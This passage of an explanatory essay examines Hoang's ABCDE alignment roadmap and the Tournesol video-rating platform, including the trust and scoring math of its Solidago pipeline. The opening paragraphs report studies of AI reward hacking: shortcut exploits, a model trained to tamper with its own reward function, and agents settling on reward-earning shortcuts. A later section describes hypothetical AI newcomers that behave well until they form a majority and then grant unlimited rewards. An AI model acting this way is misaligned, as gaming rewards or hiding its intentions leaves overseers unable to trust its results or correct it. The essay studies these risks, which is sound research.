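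DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Both started from the same base model, but the developers then trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on example answers. Other parts of their later training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Simple changes to the test environment reduced exploits by 88% without lowering the success rate. One change put the grader's private files out of the agent's reach, much as Bob's uncertainty estimate must be out of Alice's reach.

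Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks. Careless training can still lead to wireheading. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers deliberately trained a model on tasks with exploitable rewards, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function.

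These findings raise a difficulty for programmed corrigibility, because rewarding good behaviour may not teach it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that tracking the grader reliably earns reward under almost any reward function. Alice may therefore learn to study Bob whatever he rewards. She also has to discover that honest work earns more reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained with reinforcement learning on text versions of simple safety tests. They settled on shortcuts that earned reward before they came across the safe behaviour, and prompts to explore more did not fix this.

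### Many copies of everyone

A single Bob could crash and leave Alice with no reward, or an attacker could take him over. Hoang therefore wants many copies of each character. Crashes are easier to handle, because the remaining Bobs can carry on. Byzantine resilience, the ability to work correctly even when some participants are faulty or malicious, is harder to achieve. The median, which resists exaggerated votes, would also keep Alice's reward within the range of the honest Bobs' rewards if most Bobs are honest.

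Bob may also send Alice a list of numbers showing how her reward would change if, for example, Erin's data became more reliable. Hoang suggests combining the Bobs' lists with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the lists. A minority of hacked Bobs can shift it only a limited distance. The Bobs would also have to sign their messages cryptographically, or Alice could invent thousands of fake Bobs, much as attackers on a rating platform create fake accounts.

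Both kinds of median protect against a minority of bad Bobs, but not against a flaw that all of them share. Copies of one program have the same bugs, and even separately built judges may learn from similar data. Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth when its members' errors are equally large:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With 100 judges and a correlation of 0.5, the panel's average is about as accurate as that of two independent judges. To gain much from having many Bobs, designers would need to build them in different ways and from different data, which costs more than copying one Bob.

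Decentralisation also creates new problems, which Hoang names but does not solve. One, the upgrade problem, is how to admit better versions of the characters safely. Alice is likely to build the newcomers, and they could behave well until they formed a majority and then give her unlimited rewards. If there were 100 honest Bobs, she would need 101 of her own to control the median. Hoang suggests publishing the newcomers' code and having another AI check it for back doors, but that AI would also need protection from Alice.

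The specialisation problem comes from giving different Alices different tasks and rewards. Suppose one Alice promotes exercise and another promotes news, and each can send a few notifications a day or many. Each gets more attention by sending many, whatever the other does. But if both send many, users switch off all notifications, and both Alices do worse than if they had each sent a few. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when each Alice's own reward is sensible.

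The alignment burden problem, which the 2019 version calls the "moral burden" problem, is deciding which AIs should have to follow Bob's rewards, and how closely. Hoang would give Bob more influence over more influential AIs. He would not exempt small ones, because thousands of them could together cause a harm that each ignores, and a small system may grow. If a company's AI earns up to 1,000 points for sales and at most 10 from Bob, it will usually prioritize sales. Somebody has to set the relative weight of the two rewards, and the company has an interest in keeping Bob's low.

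### Can researchers solve the problems separately?

To set a single reward, Bob needs to know how reliable Erin's data are, how far to trust Dave's inferences, how uncertain Charlie is and what information is lost between them. He also needs to know what Alice can tamper with, which changes as she learns. These dependencies are hard to reconcile with the 2020 abstract's hope that the subproblems are "sufficiently orthogonal" for researchers to tackle them independently.

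An improvement to one part can make the whole system less safe. Suppose one version of Dave gets 95% of facts right but always reports 99.9% confidence, while another gets 90% right and marks most of its mistakes as doubtful. A researcher who worked only on Dave's accuracy would choose the first version, but Bob needs the second because he can penalise only the doubt that Dave reports. Even a version that reported its doubts perfectly in tests could fail once Alice had an incentive to mislead it.

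The division is easier to defend as a way to share out research than as a claim about how the finished system would behave. Hoang says he separates the jobs for ease of exposition. Researchers can still work on many of the parts separately. A cryptographer, for example, can improve digital signatures without knowing any voting theory. Bob's needs can also become requirements for the others. Dave might be required to report his uncertainty accurately even when an opponent who knows his design supplies some of the data. Researchers could work on that requirement separately, as long as somebody also tests the assembled system with Alice trying to break it. The division is hardest to defend between Bob and Alice, because whether a reward is safe depends on what the agent receiving it can corrupt.

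## What did Tournesol take up, and how was the paper received?

Tournesol, an open platform where people compare YouTube videos to decide together which ones deserve a wide audience, is the closest thing to a working version of the roadmap. Hoang does not name it in the body of the 2020 version, but he and 15 co-authors described it a year later in *Tournesol*.

### Did Tournesol come from the roadmap?

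The published papers on Tournesol show little direct link to the roadmap. The 2021 paper cites it once, in a version that Hoang had presented at a workshop. The citation comes near the end, in a list of open research problems, and supports only the definition of alignment, alongside works by Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It never presents Tournesol as an implementation of the five jobs. The later paper on Solidago, the scoring pipeline that has run the platform since September 2023, does not cite the roadmap.

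The people involved are a stronger link. The Robustly Beneficial Wiki, an undated guide to AI ethics research, lists Hoang, El-Mhamdi and Louis Faucon as its main authors, and all three later signed the 2021 paper. They call Hoang's plan the "ABCDE roadmap" and put it first under the heading of how to solve AI ethics. To learn what people would prefer to prefer, they suggest comparisons and social choice, and Tournesol uses both.

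Hoang gives a longer history in VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, where he says the platform came out of five years of discussions with EPFL colleagues, followed by a year of building it with friends in their spare time. If so, the discussions began before he wrote the first version of the roadmap. The roadmap and the platform probably both grew out of those discussions, which would explain their resemblance even if nobody built Tournesol from the paper.

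### Why start with a database?

The 2021 paper is based on the claim that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". A learning algorithm reproduces patterns in its data, and the most influential ones learn from material that almost anyone can post. Somebody who posts enough of it can therefore steer the algorithm without changing its code. Facebook had removed several billion fake accounts in a single year, so the threat is real. No method, Byzantine-resilient or not, can protect against a majority of malicious sources. The paper concludes that a secure database of human judgments has to come first. Its authors knew of none, and inferred that no learning algorithm could yet be safe.

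The first half of this argument is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. A company can train a system on untrusted data and still test what the system does or restrict what it is allowed to do. Control over data is also a matter of degree. Tournesol itself collects judgments from strangers, so it can only limit the damage any one of them can do.

Contributors pick two videos and move a slider from 0 to 100 towards the one they think is better, where 50 means they are about equal. By default, they answer only whether a video should be "largely recommended", because the designers did not want to overwhelm newcomers. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as whether a video is reliable, encourages better habits or is entertaining, and say how confident they are.

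The designers preferred comparisons to star ratings because rigorous reviewers might give mathematics videos lower reliability scores than forgiving reviewers give sloppier videos on other subjects. Comparisons reduce this problem, but contributors may still misunderstand what they are judging. Tournesol defines a reliable video as one that would improve nearly every viewer's understanding of the world, despite the viewer's biases. The authors expect most contributors to judge by the criterion's name without reading this demanding definition.

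### How Solidago turns comparisons into scores

Hoang and his colleagues replaced the 2021 scoring method with a longer one. They described it in another paper called *Tournesol*, first posted in October 2022, as an "end-to-end" pipeline "with security guarantees". In their September 2024 revision, they named the pipeline Solidago and divided it into six steps.

The first step decides how far to trust each account. Tournesol gives some trust to accounts with an email address from a domain where mass-producing fake accounts would be hard, such as a university or the World Health Organization. Gmail addresses don't count. This rule would shut out most of the public, so users can also vouch for one another. A user with trust t who vouches for n people gives each of them

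0.8 × t / (5 + n)

A fully trusted user (t = 1) who vouches for one person gives that person 0.8/6, or about 0.13. If she vouches for five people, each gets 0.8/10 = 0.08. The 5 in the formula works like five extra vouches that go to nobody. Without it, a single vouch from her would give 0.8, almost as much trust as she has.

Suppose an attacker takes over one fully trusted account and vouches for 1,000 fakes. Each fake gets about 0.0008, and together they get just under 0.8. The fakes can then vouch for one another, but trust shrinks by at least a fifth each time somebody passes it on. The total they gain is therefore at most

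0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4

This is why Solidago can guarantee that one user's vouches change the total trust on the platform by at most four times that user's own trust. If one user vouched for a million fake accounts, those accounts together would have no more trust than four fully trusted people. The effect is much smaller in ordinary use. If everyone vouches for five people, each round passes on 40% of the previous round's trust, and the total gain is about 0.67 times the user's own trust.

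The guarantee does not help much if the attacker starts with many trusted accounts. Someone who stole 500 of them could add up to 2,000 units of trust through vouches, on top of the 500 they already had. In 2021 the designers worried about a similar attack, in which someone hacks the owner of an email domain and creates accounts from it. This is one reason they keep personal domains off the trusted list.

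The second step gives each user a voting right on each video, based on trust and participation. In the 2021 design, a verified contributor who had compared a video R times got a weight of R/(R + 3) on its score, so three comparisons gave half the maximum weight and nine gave three quarters. Unverified contributors could see their own scores but had no effect on the public ones. Solidago uses degrees of trust, so a user whom a few others have vouched for can have a small voting right.

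In the third step, Solidago estimates each user's score for every video they have compared. The 2021 method used the Bradley-Terry model, which was a poor fit for a slider. The method converted the slider position to a number r between −1 and 1 and multiplied r by the gap between the two scores. When the slider was in the middle, r was 0, so the gap had no effect on the calculation. A contributor who judged two videos equally good therefore had the same effect as one who skipped the question. Solidago uses a generalised model in which a centred slider is evidence that the two scores are close.

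The fourth step puts everyone's scores on a common scale, which the roadmap had left as an open problem. *Tournesol* shows how large the differences can be. On similar videos, a contributor called "aidjango" kept the slider near the middle, while "le_science4all", evidently Hoang, pushed it towards the ends. The step adjusts for this using videos that both people have scored. If Ana gives three videos 0, 1 and 2, and Ben gives the same three 0, 3 and 6, multiplying Ana's scores by three makes them match. A fourth video that only Ana has scored, at 4, then counts as 12. This also helps when somebody has compared only excellent videos, because the shared ones show that even the video she scored lowest is good. But the method treats every difference in intensity as a difference in style, so if Ben actually cares three times as much as Ana, the adjustment hides it.

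The fifth step combines the users' scores while limiting each person's influence. The 2021 formula shows how such a limit can work. With the settings Tournesol used then, the public score ρ of a video is the number that makes the following as small as possible:

w₁|θ₁ − ρ| + w₂|θ₂ − ρ| + … + ρ²

Here θ₁ is the first contributor's own score for the video and w₁ is her weight. Each contributor pulls ρ towards her own score with a force equal to her weight, however far away that score is, and the last term pulls ρ towards zero with a force of 2ρ. If only one person has judged a video, the two forces balance at half her weight. With nine comparisons her weight is 0.75, so the public score cannot rise above 0.375, however high her own score is. Adding one more person to a larger group moves the score by at most half that person's weight. As the number of contributors grows, the pull towards zero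 matters less and the score approaches the median.

The drawback is that a superb video with only one knowledgeable reviewer keeps a score near zero. The 2021 authors found that the ranking of videos was sensitive to the settings in this formula, partly because many videos had few ratings. They also wanted honesty to be each contributor's best strategy. They cite a theorem that shows this for methods of this kind, but concede that it does not quite cover Tournesol, partly because contributors compare pairs of videos instead of scoring them one at a time.

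The sixth step converts the unbounded raw scores into a bounded range that people can read. Users can combine the criteria using their own weights, and a browser extension shows the public scores next to videos on YouTube.

### Which of the five jobs does Tournesol do?

Tournesol most closely matches Charlie. It learns individual preferences from comparisons, puts them on one scale and combines them by a rule that resists manipulation, much as the 2020 version proposed. Its default question also moves slightly from preferences towards volitions, since someone who enjoys celebrity gossip can still answer that an algorithm shouldn't recommend it to millions of people. To go further, the designers recorded how long contributors took and how they moved the slider, hoping to learn which judgments were carefully considered. In 2021 this inference was still a research plan, and a slow answer might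 only mean that the contributor was interrupted.

Charlie was also supposed to score things that nobody had judged, by having a model of each person vote on them. In Tournesol's 2021 design, a contributor's judgments covered only the videos she had compared, and predictions based on a video's channel, description or captions were left for later. This severely limits the platform, because people upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute.

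Tournesol does part of Erin's job. It gathers new data for a purpose and checks who supplied them, using email checks and vouches where Hoang had proposed digital signatures. But the data are opinions about videos and include no measurements of health, poverty or anything else in the world. The designers hoped to eventually spread the data and computation over contributors' own devices, which is similar to the roadmap's proposal to keep records on many computers.

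Nothing in the pipeline corresponds to Dave. Charlie was meant to score likely states of the world, whereas Tournesol scores videos, so each contributor has to guess what would happen if a million people watched one. If most contributors wrongly think that a health video is harmless, no later step brings in evidence to the contrary. Dave would also estimate the probability that a suspicious account was fake. Solidago instead limits what any account can do, which is cruder but does not require a good theory of how attackers behave.

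Bob has no counterpart either, because Tournesol has no agent to reward. Bob was meant to ensure that Alice gained nothing by deceiving her judges, whereas Tournesol's designers try to ensure that human contributors gain nothing by exaggerating. A sorted list takes Alice's place, and it cannot plan or tamper with its own scores. The dangers that Bob was meant to prevent would appear only if somebody trained a powerful recommender to maximise Tournesol's scores. The 2021 paper calls the use of its database for alignment "the most challenging" of the problems it raises, and says it is unclear how to do this in a way that is robust to Goodhart's law.

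### Whose judgments are they?

The platform's contributors are volunteers, and *Tournesol* predicts that young, male, technology-savvy people will be overrepresented among them. The trusted email domains also favour people who work or study at recognised institutions. In the May 2021 data, a few contributors had supplied most of the ratings. The limits on individual influence stop these few from dictating the scores, but don't correct a bias that most contributors share. Contributors also mostly compared videos they thought especially worth recommending, so the early database contained more information about which good videos were best than about which videos were harmful.

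The designers were considering giving more weight to contributors from underrepresented groups. If women made up a fifth of the contributors, each woman's vote would have to count four times as much as a man's for the two groups to have equal influence. But the weights would depend on what people reported about themselves, so an attacker would register every fake account as a woman. The correction would also work only for characteristics that Tournesol asks about. And the few women who join a technical project may not think like those who don't.

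The designers also wanted to give experts more weight on subjects such as vaccination, where misconceptions are common. This could counteract the first correction if the experts come mostly from groups that are already overrepresented. A platform can defend either choice, but the public scores would then reflect both the judgments and the designers' decision about whose judgment should count.

### How others received the work

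Hoang presented a version of the roadmap, *Towards Robust End-to-End Alignment*, at SafeAI, a workshop on AI safety held in Honolulu on 27 January 2019 as part of AAAI, a leading AI conference. The *SafeAI 2019* page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge lists Hoang's as one of 22 papers, in a session on new paradigms in AI safety. It was not one of the five candidates for the best paper award. The paper appeared in the published proceedings, according to *SafeAI@AAAI 2019*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. Hoang used the phrase "robust end-to-end alignment" in the workshop paper's title a month before he adopted it on arXiv.

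The roadmap seems to have no published review or rebuttal. Alignment researchers did discuss Tournesol in the forum post *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, written a month after the site opened to contributors. According to the post, Hoang thought YouTube's recommender had a high probability of becoming an artificial general intelligence within about ten years. The post's author thought this less likely but took it seriously, because YouTube had enormous amounts of data, rich owners and a financial reason to keep improving its predictions.

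One commenter objected that a recommender much larger than GPT-3, then a leading language model, could cost more to run than it earned. Running GPT-3 cost about six cents per thousand tokens (fragments of text), while a YouTube creator earned perhaps one to three cents per advertisement viewed. The commenter also argued that a company trying to build general intelligence would build it first. The second point has held up better, since running costs have fallen steeply and the most capable systems have come from companies that set out to build general models.

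The discussion also covered self-fulfilling predictions, as when a recommender polarises viewers who then want more polarising videos. A commenter objected that a system trained only to predict past data gains nothing from this, because it can't change the past. The post's author agreed but said the problem could arise with reinforcement learning, which researchers had already tried on YouTube. The roadmap assumes that Alice learns this way.

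The post makes a stronger case for Tournesol as a source of research data. Researchers could use a large set of considered judgments to test methods for learning values, whatever happens to YouTube's algorithm. Errors and attacks in the data would also show them which assumptions about human feedback are realistic. This benefit depends on Tournesol attracting enough contributors, as the post acknowledges.

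A reader of the post also suggested letting users dispute one another's ratings and giving a disputed rating less weight until its author explained it. Someone apparently from the Tournesol team replied that the current algorithms were provisional and proposed asking contributors for a written comment whenever they claimed the highest confidence. Explanations would help others spot careless or mistaken ratings. But a dispute button would give organised groups a new way to silence contributors they disliked, so disputes would need the same limits on each account's influence as votes.
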